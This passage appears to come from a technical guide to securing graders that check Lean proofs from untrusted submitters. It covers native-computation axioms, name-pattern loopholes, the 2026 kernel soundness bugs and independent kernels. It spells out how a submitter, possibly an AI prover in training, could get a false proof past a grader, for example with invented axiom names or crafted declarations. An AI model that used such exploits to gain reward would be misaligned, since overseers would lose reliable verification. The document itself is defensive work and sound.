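The tactic `bv_decide` uses the same function for statements about bit vectors, which are fixed-length rows of bits like the integers inside a processor. Take the claim that for any two 64-bit numbers x and y, the bitwise "and" of x and y is never larger than x. Trying every pair would take 2¹²⁸ cases. The tactic instead works roughly like this:

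1. It simplifies the statement. If this already proves it, the tactic stops and needs no special axiom.
2. It translates what remains into a circuit of logical gates, a step called bit-blasting, and writes the circuit as one large logical formula that would be satisfiable if the claim had a counterexample.
3. It gives the formula to an external program, a SAT solver, which searches for such a counterexample. If there is none, the solver returns a certificate of that fact.
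4. A compiled Lean program checks the certificate and repeats the bit-blasting, to confirm that the formula really came from the original statement. Its answer becomes the axiom.

A faulty solver can't get a false statement accepted, because its certificate would fail the check. But the user still relies on the compiled program that checks the certificate.

The logic becomes inconsistent if a function's compiled code disagrees with its logical definition on even one input. Suppose a library contains a function f for which the definition gives f(0) = 0 and the compiled code returns 1. Then `decide` proves f(0) = 0, `native_decide` adds an axiom that implies f(0) = 1, and together these give 0 = 1. From this contradiction, a submitter can prove any statement, including `target`. The kernel works correctly when it accepts such a proof, because each step follows from the axioms it received. The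 function need not be related to the theorem, so a mismatch anywhere in an allowed library is enough.

*Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reported such a mismatch in a release candidate of Lean 4.25.0 on 31 October 2025. The compiler had got a constant wrong for the 64-bit unsigned integer type, and Irving showed that this led to a contradiction. Neither the build nor the kernel reported an error. Henrik Böving announced a fix less than five hours later.

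### One axiom for each computation

Up to version 4.28, all native computations in Lean relied on the same general axioms. Lean's *Standard Axioms* lists them and notes that they are mathematically trivial. `Lean.trustCompiler` asserts only `True`. `Lean.ofReduceBool` states that if `Lean.reduceBool a` equals `b`, then `a` equals `b`, and in Lean's logic `Lean.reduceBool` returns its input. The danger came from a special rule that made Lean's kernel evaluate `Lean.reduceBool a` by calling the compiled code for `a` and accepting the result.

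*ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro, 2025) objects that `Lean.ofReduceBool` stood for more than trust in the compiler, because any library or submission could extend the compiler with replacement code, and every such replacement came under the same axiom name. The axiom list was therefore nearly useless except for checking that the name was absent. Someone who accepted `bv_decide` couldn't easily tell its uses of the axiom from any others.

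On 3 February 2026 Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced the replacement. The tactic now runs the computation itself and declares a separate axiom for that one result, and the kernel no longer calls the compiler. For a small test theorem proved with `bv_decide`, the output of `#print axioms` changed as follows:

| Lean version | Axioms listed for `bv_axiomCheck` |
|---|---|
| Up to 4.28 | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, `Lean.trustCompiler` |
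| From 4.29 | `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound`, `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5` |

The change reached users on 27 March in *Lean 4.29.0* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026). The developers have deprecated the old mechanism and plan to remove it.

The new list is clearly better for a human reader. It shows how many computations a theorem depends on and which tactic made each one, and clicking an axiom's name in an editor jumps to the place that added it. Kim Morrison asked for a note on each generated axiom explaining what the user is trusting. Eric Wieser liked the idea but worried about the size of compiled files if a project generates many of them.

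The new form is also easier for independent kernels to check. The Lean Language Reference explains that lean4checker and Comparator could not check the old proofs because they had no access to the compiler. An ordinary axiom needs no compiler, so another kernel should be able to check everything in the proof except the axiom. But the computation now happens only once, while the submission's own code may be running, and replaying the proof doesn't repeat it.

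### Three graders and the new names

A grader that looks for particular axiom names can give a different verdict after this change without anyone editing its rules. Consider three ways to treat the axioms behind `target`:

- The *old-name ban* rejects a proof that uses `Lean.ofReduceBool` or `sorryAx` and accepts everything else.
- The *standard list* permits `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice` and rejects everything else.
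- The *name pattern* permits those three and any axiom whose name begins with `target._native.native_decide.`

Here are their verdicts on a few submissions:

| How the submission proves `target` | Old-name ban | Standard list | Name pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| With `nlinarith` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| With `native_decide` for 4 < 3 · 3, in Lean 4.28 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same proof in Lean 4.29 or later | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
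| From an axiom that the submitter wrote, under an arbitrary name | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| From an axiom that the submitter wrote, under a name that fits the pattern | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

The ban on the old names stopped catching native computation when Lean changed the names. It was already a poor rule because it accepts any axiom the submitter invents, but a setter who tested only `sorry` and `native_decide` might not have noticed this before the upgrade. The standard list needs no change, and Comparator's sample configuration, SafeVerify and AXLE's default setting all use it.

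The name pattern permits honest native computation, as intended, but it can still reject an honest proof that does the calculation in a lemma called `base_case`, because the axiom's name then begins with `base_case`. A setter who can't predict lemma names needs a broader pattern.

The last row of the table shows why callers should avoid patterns for untrusted code. Lean lets a file declare an axiom under almost any name, so a matching name doesn't show that a computation took place or that it returned `true`. According to Axiom's *Changelog* (2026), AXLE began supporting patterns on 8 April, in the same update that added Lean 4.29.0. The documentation of `verify_proof` recommends patterns for permitting `native_decide`, but warns about untrusted code because of this weakness. For Lean 4.28 and earlier, it tells callers to permit the three old axioms by their exact names.

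Carneiro and Böving had run into the same difficulty in 2025. Carneiro suggested giving `bv_decide` its own version of the general axiom, so that readers could recognize its uses. Böving objected that anyone else could use that axiom too. Carneiro agreed that a separate axiom wouldn't help against an adversary, though it would make tracking easier.

A stricter grader could read what each axiom asserts and repeat the calculation. This would catch an invented axiom that asserts the conclusion of `target`, but it would not be enough if the submission had also changed what the compiled code does. Carneiro posted a demonstration of this for the old system. Its axiom list looked like that of a genuine `bv_decide` proof, and the definitions he printed afterwards also looked normal. He concluded that accepting such a proof requires trusting the whole process that produced it, including the elaborator.

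AXLE now also has an option, `allow_bv_decide`, that permits only the usual axioms and those `bv_decide` generates. It has no effect before Lean 4.29.0. Axiom does not explain how the service recognizes the generated axioms. Since AXLE relies on the environment in which the candidate's code ran, the option seems best suited to code the caller has some reason to trust. Comparator's README describes permitting axioms only by exact name. Lean generates the names of the new axioms while it compiles the submission, so in practice a setter who uses Comparator has to do without native computation or add the names after looking at the proof.

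### The string function that gave two answers

In September 2026 the code-auditing company Trail of Bits published a Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows it in Lean 4.33.1 with the editor's blue check marks beside it. The company had found the underlying fault with GPT-5.6 while trying out a new code review method.

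The fault was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function in Lean's core library that cuts a piece out of a string. For a one-byte piece at a position enormously far past the end of the string, the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. A Lean proof could combine the logical result with the natively computed one to derive that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

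| | The `String.Pos.Raw.extract` fault |
|---|---|
| Class | Mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled code, together with a memory fault in the compiled code |
| Versions affected | All stable versions up to 4.33.1 |
| Checks that missed it | The editor's check marks and an ordinary build |
| Check that revealed it | `#print axioms`, which listed `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` besides the three standard axioms |
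| Repair of the memory fault | Proposed about 90 minutes after the report, merged after about three hours |
| Repair of the mismatch | Five days after the report |
| First version with the patch | 4.34.0-rc1 |

The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 classify the memory fault as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Fixing it did not make the two versions of the function agree, so a separate fix followed five days later.

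Trail of Bits stressed that this was not a fault in the kernel. A grader that allowed only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof because of its extra axiom. A grader that also allowed `native_decide` axioms by name pattern could have accepted it, even if it checked that the axiom came from a real computation, because the compiled code did return that answer.

An import whitelist would not have helped, because the function is part of Lean itself and is available even to a submission that imports only Mathlib or has no import line. The setter could have kept it out of the proof only by refusing native computation.

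The repair also doesn't protect graders that stay on an older version of Lean, as many do to keep their results comparable. AXLE's documentation, for instance, lists environments for Lean 4.26, 4.27 and 4.28, all of which are affected. A grader that permits native computation in an old version accepts a proof method that people already know how to use to derive a contradiction, and any faults found later will also remain in that version.

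### One theorem or the whole environment

`#print axioms target` lists only the axioms that `target` depends on. Another kind of check examines every declaration in a file and all its imports, whether or not `target` depends on them. The two checks need different lists of permitted axioms.

Mathlib's developers run the second kernel, nanoda, over the whole library every day. In *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?*, Hanson (2026) asked in January why the check permitted this axiom in addition to the three standard ones, even though Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`.

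Chris Bailey explained that the exception for the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` was there because of Lean's core library. The definitions of `Lean.reduceBool` and `Lean.reduceNat` refer to the axiom so that `#print axioms` reports it whenever a proof uses either function. Every Lean environment includes these definitions, so a kernel that checks everything must check them too. Without the exception, the daily run would flag two definitions that no theorem in Mathlib needs.

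The exception was harmless for Mathlib. The configuration didn't permit `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so it would still have caught an ordinary proof by `native_decide`. Robin Arnez added that nanoda can't run compiled code, and that for nanoda the axiom asserts only that `True` is true.

A grader for single theorems should not copy that list. Arnez also showed that `Lean.ofReduceBool` can be proved from `Lean.trustCompiler` in Lean, with a proof that depends on the official kernel's old rule for calling the compiler. If only that kernel checks a theorem, a grader that permits `Lean.trustCompiler` therefore permits native computation, even if it forbids `Lean.ofReduceBool`.

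The difference also matters when a submission proves `target` with `nlinarith` but contains an unused lemma that relies on `native_decide`. The axiom list for `target` contains only standard axioms, so a per-theorem check rightly accepts it. A check of the whole environment reports the lemma. That is right for a library, where someone may cite the lemma later, but too strict for a grader judging only one theorem.

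*Comparator* combines the two approaches sensibly, since it checks axioms theorem by theorem but replays the whole submission.

### Should a grader permit native computation?

The main argument for permitting native code is speed. In December 2025 Böving said that it runs exactly the same program several orders of magnitude faster than the kernel does. He was replying, in *Automated verification of native_decide*, to GasStationManager (2025), who had proposed counting a use of `native_decide` as verified if someone finds another Lean proof of the same goal without it. AI systems would search for these proofs.

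GasStationManager had tried this with an agent built on Claude Code. The agent eventually replaced every use of native computation in the AI system Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and in a few of Kimina Prover's solutions to miniF2F. These proofs use native computation mostly for small base cases, which the kernel can handle. Böving doubted that the method would extend to large ones. A SAT solver's certificate can take up hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, and a proof that spells out each step of checking it would overwhelm the kernel just as the certificate would.

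The loss of speed from removing `native_decide` can be tolerable. Alfredo Moreira-Rosa used it while developing an automated proof for his own project, then removed it once the proof was finished. The version without it was about ten times slower.

Bit-vector proofs are the strongest case for an exception. Carneiro suspected that `bv_decide` used native computation more often than it had to and could leave small problems to the kernel. Böving replied that most practical problems have circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and that the tactic stores them in hash tables, which the kernel evaluates poorly. He estimated that perhaps 0.1 percent of users would benefit from a kernel version for tiny problems. Carneiro answered that Mathlib and a related library had no uses of the tactic, so no such percentage could be calculated from them. Both may be right, since Böving was thinking of research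 and industrial projects outside Mathlib.

Böving also argued that the trusted code behind `bv_decide` is limited, because the tactic runs only programs from Lean's core library, where one can review the replacements. The manual likewise calls honest tactics such as `bv_decide` generally trustworthy, because they add a fixed and vetted body of code to what one has to trust, whereas `native_decide` adds every replacement in every library. The string fault weakens this argument somewhat, because it was in the core library and lasted through every stable version up to 4.33.1. But it affected `native_decide`, and nothing in Trail of Bits' account suggests that `bv_decide` ever called the function in that way.

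However, a ban on `native_decide` restricts some kinds of mathematics more than others. Kevin Buzzard remarked that keeping it out of the Fermat's Last Theorem project hardly hinders him because his own proof is conceptual. Shreyas Srinivas objected to using it in the Equational Theories Project because the proofs wouldn't pass lean4checker, which he did not want to turn off. Weiyi Wang was more concerned about Mathlib's reputation, arguing that if it allowed native computation, the idea that the library could be wrong would spread even if it were false.

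Morrison wanted the owners of AI systems to turn native computation off by default. This seems right for a grader too, and the standard list of axioms enforces it. A setter who needs `bv_decide` for problems about hardware or low-level code can permit it there and report those results separately. In training, a model can earn the same reward for a small computation by using `decide +kernel`, so it has little reason to learn to use the riskier `native_decide`. AXLE's repair tool tries to replace `native_decide` with `decide +kernel` in existing proofs. Since June 2026, it has warned the user and left the original in place when the replacement fails.

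### The proposal to forbid replaced code

People have also looked for a version of native computation that mathematicians could accept. In *idea*, Meiburg (February 2025) proposed an option that would make `native_decide` fail if the program it ran contained any function replaced through `implemented_by` or `extern`. It would still allow `csimp` replacements, which come with a proof. Meiburg thought most of the distrust of `native_decide` came from how easily anyone can attach `implemented_by` to a function, and that without it a contradiction would be hard enough to reach.

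Wieser pointed out that the option would rule out adding natural numbers, because their compiled arithmetic is itself a replacement. Meiburg then considered allowing `extern`, but Wieser answered that one can use it to get around a ban on `implemented_by`. Srinivas expected that the option would lose much of the speed that made `native_decide` attractive and would not win anyone over.

Wieser later added that `csimp` wasn't safe either. Carneiro explained that one reason is that the proof behind a `csimp` rule may use an axiom, and the compiler doesn't record this. If the rule rests on a false assumption, the compiled program can give wrong answers while the list of axioms shows only the native computation.

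Carneiro preferred to have Lean list all the replacements that a native computation uses, much as `#print axioms` lists axioms. A user could then permit the ones for natural numbers and refuse the rest. Lean would have to write this list during compilation. Morrison thought the problem with `csimp` could be fixed but gave it low priority.

How much such a list would have helped with the later faults depends on how strictly a grader used it. A grader that permitted every replacement in Lean's core library would have accepted the string function. This is roughly the policy Meiburg had in mind when he spoke of trusting the compiler and core but not his own code. A grader that permitted only replacements for arithmetic on natural numbers would have rejected the string function, but also honest calculations that handle text. Neither policy would protect against a bug in the compiler itself, such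 as the one Irving reported.

Verifying the compiler would address that last problem. Voss guessed this might take tens of millions of dollars in labour. Böving said the Lean developers don't want to do it, because they would have to repair the proofs each time they changed the compiler. He thought it more realistic to build separate, trustworthy engines for native computation. Jason Rute suggested making the kernel itself faster, with each improvement formally verified in lean4lean, so that fewer proofs would need compiled code.

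## Custom tactics in the allowed libraries and faults in the kernel (July to September 2026)

Without native computation, a library's compiled code can affect a proof only through its tactics. A grader that allows `import Mathlib` allows a great many tactics, most of which nobody has proved correct. As *Trust* argues, this doesn't matter, because the kernel checks whatever term a tactic builds.

Repairs to two of Lean's own tactics in 2026 illustrate the argument. `grind`, by Leonardo de Moura and Kim Morrison, collects facts about a goal, merges terms that must be equal and calls specialised solvers. `lia` handles linear arithmetic over the integers, in which variables may be added or multiplied by constants but not by each other. According to slides by Lean's developers, `grind` produces ordinary proof terms that the kernel can check. Some of those terms were wrong:

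- Until August, `grind` could mistake two ways of writing the same bit-vector constant for two different values. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) reports that in one case this led to a proof that the kernel rejected.
- Until September, `lia` and `grind` could build a bad proof when an integer expression had a different structure from the polynomial that represented it. For instance, x + 3 + x and 2x + 3 are the same polynomial but different expressions, so a proof about one needs an extra step before it applies to the other. The kernel rejected these proofs too, according to the Lean Language Reference.
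- The same September release repaired the engine that matches rules to terms for `grind`, which could go wrong on patterns where a variable occurs twice. A rule such as x − x = 0 should apply to a − a but not to a − b.

The release notes list no rejected proof for the third fault, but the kernel would not accept a − b = 0 by that rule. Faults like these can make the kernel reject an honest author's valid proof, but they do not make it accept a false theorem.

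### What else a tactic's code can do

The argument covers only the term that a tactic builds, not anything else the tactic's code does while Lean compiles the file. A sandbox protects the machine's files from that code, and a separate check like Comparator's protects the kernel's memory.

The code can also send declarations straight to the kernel. Lean's elaborator normally does this by calling `addDecl` after running its own checks. A metaprogram can call `addDecl` with a declaration that the elaborator would never have produced. If the kernel relies on one of the elaborator's checks without repeating it, the kernel will accept a declaration that fails that check. Moving the kernel's check to another process doesn't help, because the declaration is plain data and can be exported intact.

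An allowed library may give the submitter the tools to write code that does this deliberately, even if the library's own tactics are not designed to do any of it.

### Does importing only Mathlib remove these tools?

An import whitelist that allows only `Mathlib` does not keep out metaprogramming. Mathlib defines its tactics in Lean, so it imports the parts of Lean that define metaprogramming. Because plain imports are transitive, a submission whose only import is `Mathlib` also receives those parts, including `addDecl`. Even with no imports, a Lean file can define macros and run programs with `#eval`.

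The strict template, in which the submitter supplies only the text after `:=`, doesn't prevent metaprogramming either. Lean's `run_tac` tactic executes arbitrary tactic code inside a proof, so a grader that uses the template still has to reject it and similar tactics.

Lean's module system makes access less automatic because files no longer pass on every import. A file that begins with `module` also uses `meta import` for code it needs during compilation. In an example from the 4.33.0 notes, a file includes `meta import Lean.PostprocessTraces` before using a command that rearranges diagnostic output. A grader could therefore permit `import Mathlib` and refuse every `meta import`.

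This restriction works only if the grader writes the header, because a submitter could leave out the word `module`. Library authors can set the `requiresModuleSystem` option for packages that expect the newer system, but it only produces a warning when a file without the header imports the package.

Even with a fixed header, the tools available to a submission depend on which imports Mathlib marks as public in the version the grader uses. A setter can test this by compiling a file that has the permitted header and mentions `Lean.addDecl`. If the name resolves, the whitelist hasn't removed the tool. If it doesn't resolve, that is weaker evidence that the whitelist works, because other functions also reach the kernel. The module system also had its own soundness fault, which Lean 4.33.0 fixed, so it is better to treat the system as a convenience than as a barrier against an attacker.

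### The faults of summer 2026

Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers published five releases that repaired the kernel or the code beneath it. The table lists the faults that the release notes identify as threats to soundness. The last four appear in the notes for 4.34.0, but the repairs had reached users three weeks earlier, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

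| Fault | First repaired in | Found by | Did it need a metaprogram? | Did it affect Comparator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check for free variables in opaque declarations | 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, in the kernel's process | No |
| Unchecked arguments in nested inductive types (the Collatz case) | 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Yes |
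| Universe levels that the kernel failed to recognise as possibly `Prop` | 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named | Not stated | Yes |
| Names that clash with the kernel's own auxiliary names | 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named | Apparently, in the kernel's process | No |
| Fault in the module system | 4.33.0, 10 August | Not named | Apparently, in the kernel's process | No |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | 4.33.1, 21 August | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Needed a deliberately constructed input | Not stated |
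| Wrong answer about whether something is a proposition | 4.33.1, 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Needed a deliberately constructed input | Not stated |
| Overflow of a reference counter | 4.33.1, 21 August | Selsam, with internal models | Needed a deliberately constructed input | Not stated |
| Wrong results from old versions of the arithmetic library GMP | 4.33.1, 21 August | Not named | Not stated | Not stated |

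The two entries marked "apparently" are inferences. The 4.33.0 notes divide the soundness bugs into those that only a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process can exploit and those that survive the export and so affect Comparator. The notes put these two bugs in the first group.

A setter should assume that the three faults Selsam reported affected Comparator in its default configuration, which runs only Lean's official kernel. The 4.34.0 notes describe these faults as relevant to anyone who checks proofs from an untrusted source.

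Hulin's fault involves free variables, which stand for things a proof has assumed temporarily, such as n halfway through the proof of `target`. A finished declaration must not contain a free variable, because nothing outside the proof fixes what it refers to. Lean's kernel checked for free variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose values Lean doesn't unfold. The Lean Language Reference played down the danger because malicious code in the kernel's process already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. That is true, and for the same reason a check inside the submission's own process can't protect a grader.

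### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July, Kumar published a repository with a Lean proof of the conjecture's negation.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, on the discussion site Tildes, skybrian quotes long passages from de Moura's account of what happened. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, Joachim Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and new releases followed.

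The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An author defines an inductive type by listing the ways to construct its elements. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This type is nested because its definition uses it inside another type, `List`. The kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a special version of `List` for trees, and works with that instead.

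Some types have phantom parameters, which none of their constructor fields use. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped any argument in such a position without checking it. An argument of the wrong type could therefore lead to a proof of a contradiction. Ordinary source code couldn't trigger this because Lean's elaborator checks the same argument. De Moura called it a bug in the implementation rather than a flaw in Lean's theory. The fix makes the kernel check the argument too.

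Comparator alone would have accepted the proof, since the bad declaration survives the export. Unexpectedly, a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's Rust kernel, accepted it too. nanoda did check the phantom argument, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, the terms that take one field out of a structure. It did not verify the name of the structure's type. Kumar's proof exploited both faults.

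Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. A grader with an up-to-date copy of nanoda would therefore have rejected the Collatz proof even before Lean's developers knew about the bug in their own kernel. The Lean Language Reference advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both kernels. As a precaution, Lean 4.33.0 also made the official kernel check the same field of projections.

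It is unclear how a proof came to combine two such recent faults. Kumar believed the timing was coincidental but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced in the same month because models strong enough to find them had become available. AI models helped find at least five of the nine faults in the table, which fits his suggestion. But the developers and others were also looking much harder by then, so the dates alone can't show how much was due to stronger models.

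### Three faults reported from OpenAI

Selsam's reports in August concerned three different parts of the kernel and its surroundings.

The first was Lean's test for definitional equality. The test is sound, meaning that it accepts two terms only if they are definitionally equal, but it is incomplete, so it sometimes rejects terms that are equal. For example, it may accept that a equals b and that b equals c, but reject that a equals c when it compares a and c directly.

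To save time, the kernel stored the results of successful comparisons and grouped the terms into classes. After it had successfully compared a with b and b with c, all three were in one class, so it returned yes for a and c. The result of a comparison therefore depended on which comparisons the kernel had already made.

The harm came from relying on two different answers within one construction, though each answer might seem harmless because a and c are equal. For every inductive type, the kernel generates a function called a recursor, which carries out induction and recursion on that type. A crafted input made the kernel generate a recursor whose type did not match its computation rules, which led to a contradiction. An OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits.

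The developers replaced the classes with a plain record of the pairs compared. As a second layer of protection, they made the kernel check the recursors it generates and confirm that each computation rule gives a result of the expected type. They say this changes nothing for well-formed types. It should stop similar faults even if a future bug has a different cause.

Selsam's second fault concerned the boundary between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel rejects terms that take a data field out of a proof. Otherwise, one could prove that a number greater than 2 exists, once using 3 and once using 5, and extracting the numbers from these two equal proofs would give 3 = 5.

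To apply this rule, the kernel has to determine whether something is a proposition. It used to compute the type as far as possible and check the result. If the computation got stuck, the kernel defaulted to "not a proposition" and skipped the rule, when it should have rejected the term. The fix makes the kernel require a definite result. The developers found a copy of the old test elsewhere in the kernel and had to fix it separately.

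The third fault was in memory management. Lean keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and releases the object when none are left. With enough references, the counter overflowed, and the kernel could keep using memory it had already released. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction. The repair freezes an object's counter when it reaches the limit, so Lean never releases that object.

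A memory limit on the checking process would probably have blocked this attack. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests proof checkers, the official kernel needs 9.9 gigabytes to check the site's Mathlib test, so a 16-gigabyte limit would have left enough room for ordinary submissions. That limit would be too low for some of the huge proofs that AI companies now publish.

The August release also changed how the kernel calculates with very large numbers. The kernel uses GMP, an outside library for arithmetic with integers of any size. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or newer. It also rejects numbers larger than 128 megabytes, roughly 300 million decimal digits, unless the user raises the limit. The notes contain no report of anyone deriving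 a contradiction from the GMP bugs.

### How independent is a second kernel?

A second kernel helps only if its faults differ from those of the first. The release notes and de Moura's account give these results:

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types | Did not have this fault, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz proof through another bug | Had the same fault |
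| Possible `Prop` levels | No specific result, though the notes recommend checkers like nanoda against faults of this kind | No result given |
| Order-dependent equality | Caught both exploits | No result given |
| Wrong answer about propositions | Accepted the same bad proof | Believed not to have the fault |
| Reference counter overflow | Not affected | No result given, but it runs on the same Lean runtime |
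| Old versions of GMP | No specific result; kernels without GMP would catch the error | No result given, but it uses Lean's arithmetic |

nanoda has a different author and a different programming language from the official kernel, yet both accepted the same bad proof because of the proposition test. Hindustan Times told its readers that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Hindustan Times was explaining why the Lean FRO had "full confidence" in Anthropic's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis the day after its announcement. The claim holds for most of the faults in the table, but the exception is serious because the two kernels shared it without sharing code or a runtime. The likeliest reason is that people who write a new kernel look to the official one to learn what the rules are, and can adopt its mistakes along with them.

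lean4lean shares more with the official kernel. Its treatment of inductive types is a port of the original, so it had the Collatz fault too. *Lean4Lean* (2024), the paper that introduced Mario Carneiro's kernel, already acknowledged that there were reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent checker. A kernel written in Lean depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which matters for faults such as the counter overflow.

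A grader that ran both lean4lean and an up-to-date nanoda alongside the official kernel would probably have caught both proofs. The up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the Collatz proof, which exploited a fault that lean4lean shared. lean4lean would probably have rejected the bad proof about propositions, which nanoda accepted.

The extra check need not take long. On the Arena's Mathlib test, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16 and lean4lean 40. The bigger problem is that another kernel can reject a correct proof. Lean4lean rejects 7 of the Arena's 150 valid tests, including a large one called `navier-stokes-euler`. If only lean4lean rejects a submission, a grader could send it to a person for review.

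In late November 2026, the Arena listed 36 checkers, in languages from Haskell to COBOL. They give a grader fewer than 36 independent checks, because the list includes two versions of the official kernel and pairs such as `kefir` and `kefir-wasm`, which have the same version number. All three kernels discussed here reject all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs, which is good evidence that they no longer have the known faults that the tests cover.

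It is weaker evidence about unknown faults. *Lean4Lean* argues that soundness bugs are rare and usually come from errors that developers never considered, so nobody has written tests for them. Disagreements between kernels can reveal such bugs without anyone anticipating them. But not every disagreement is a bug. The Arena has a separate group of corner cases that a checker may either accept or reject, and the official kernel and other checkers often differ on them.

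Another approach is to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel, and the work has already revealed one soundness bug, since fixed. It matters which parts the proof covers, because a proof about function types would not have revealed the missing check in nested inductive types in the Collatz case.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

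*Type Checking in Lean 4*, the guide that contains the chapter *Trust*, describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct elements of Lean's logical language. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with the Machine Logic post *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He said he wasn't gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, and a monstrous new one might turn up the next day. But he thought there were lessons to draw.

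The summer's faults support a version of the argument for a smaller kernel. The Collatz fault and the name clash both arose because the kernel rewrites nested types into simpler ones. A program outside the kernel could do this rewriting and submit the result to the kernel, as Lean 3 did. The standard argument about tactics would then apply to the rewriting too, because the kernel would reject a declaration produced by a mistake in that program, just as it rejects a proof produced by a mistake in `grind`.

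Moving work out of the kernel has drawbacks. Translated types are more awkward to use, and the kernel has to check the longer terms that replace its built-in shortcuts. A kernel without fast arithmetic would avoid GMP's bugs but could not check many proofs that involve large numbers. A smaller kernel on the same runtime would still have been exposed to the counter overflow.

De Moura concluded instead that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the bad proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that users have to keep both kernels up to date. That was a fair reading in July, but three weeks later a single bad proof exploiting the fault in the proposition test passed both the official kernel and nanoda, which weakens his conclusion. The FRO had meanwhile promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent kernels, and the recursor check is an example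 of the hardening.

### Would a ban on metaprogramming have helped?

Suppose a grader had managed to stop submissions from running any metaprogram of their own, while still allowing Mathlib's tactics. For the main faults, the outcome would probably have been as follows:

| Fault | Would the ban have blocked it? |
|---|---|
| Free variables in opaque declarations | Yes, because it needed a malicious metaprogram |
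| The Collatz proof | Yes, because the elaborator rejects the bad declaration |
| Selsam's three faults | Probably, because they needed deliberately constructed input, which the notes contrast with ordinary source code |
| Old versions of GMP | Perhaps not, because ordinary source code can contain large numbers and ask the kernel to calculate with them |

The phrase "deliberately constructed" is looser than "only through metaprogramming", de Moura's description of the Collatz fault. Lean users can write proof terms by hand, so source text alone might trigger a fault that depends on an unusual term. A ban would have been useful in 2026, but a grader still needs a sound kernel.

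Enforcing the ban is harder. Word filters are too easy to evade. A better method is to have Lean parse each command with the grammar of the permitted libraries, and run it only if the command and all its tactics are on an approved list. The list must exclude commands that extend the grammar and tactics such as `run_tac`. Someone has to review it with every new version of Mathlib.

For `target`, an honest prover would lose nothing under a ban, since `nlinarith` comes with the library. People who write longer proofs often define small macros or tactics for repeated steps. They could still run these locally and submit the explicit proof that results, but this can make the submission much longer and more likely to break when the library changes. An AI system in training could no longer learn to write reusable tactics, because the grader would give no credit for a proof that contains one.

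A grader need not ban every unusual feature. For example, it can allow adding a lemma to the simplifier's rules with the `simp` attribute, because this runs no new code from the submitter.

A grader could also restrict what the kernel receives instead of what the submitter runs. Most competition problems need no new inductive types in the proof, so the grader could inspect the exported proof and reject any inductive type that comes from neither the permitted libraries nor the trusted copy. This rule would have blocked the Collatz proof and both exploits of the equality fault, because each needed a specially made inductive type. It is also much easier to check than a ban on metaprogramming, since the export lists every declaration by kind. The rule is too strict for coding tasks and large formalization projects, where people routinely define their own data types and structures.

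## Pinning a whole benchmark: files, versions and importable libraries (2026)

Someone setting a single theorem can write the trusted copy by hand, run Comparator on a clean machine and look into anything odd. A public benchmark requires the same work for hundreds of problems and for submissions from strangers, while Lean, Mathlib and the checkers keep changing. The best-documented case is lean-eval, which Lean's developers started in April 2026.

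According to LeanEval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the problems should be hard to formalize but usually not open, preferably with a public informal proof. To keep the set difficult, the organizer usually dropped problems that the AI prover Aristotle could solve in a single query. A solution only has to be correct and pass Comparator, and it earns no credit for being readable or reusable. *Live Lean Triathlon*, another benchmark, gives lean-eval's size as 60 problems, but the set has since grown a good deal. By early September 2026, LeanEval credited the leading system, Axiom Prover, with 264 solved problems.

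### Statement, submission and bridge

Each problem has its own small Lean project, which a tool generates from the author's statement. `Challenge.lean` is the trusted copy. The solver writes `Submission.lean`, which for the running example could be:

```
import Mathlib

namespace Submission

theorem target (n : Nat) (h : 2 < n) : 4 < n * n := by
  nlinarith

end Submission
```

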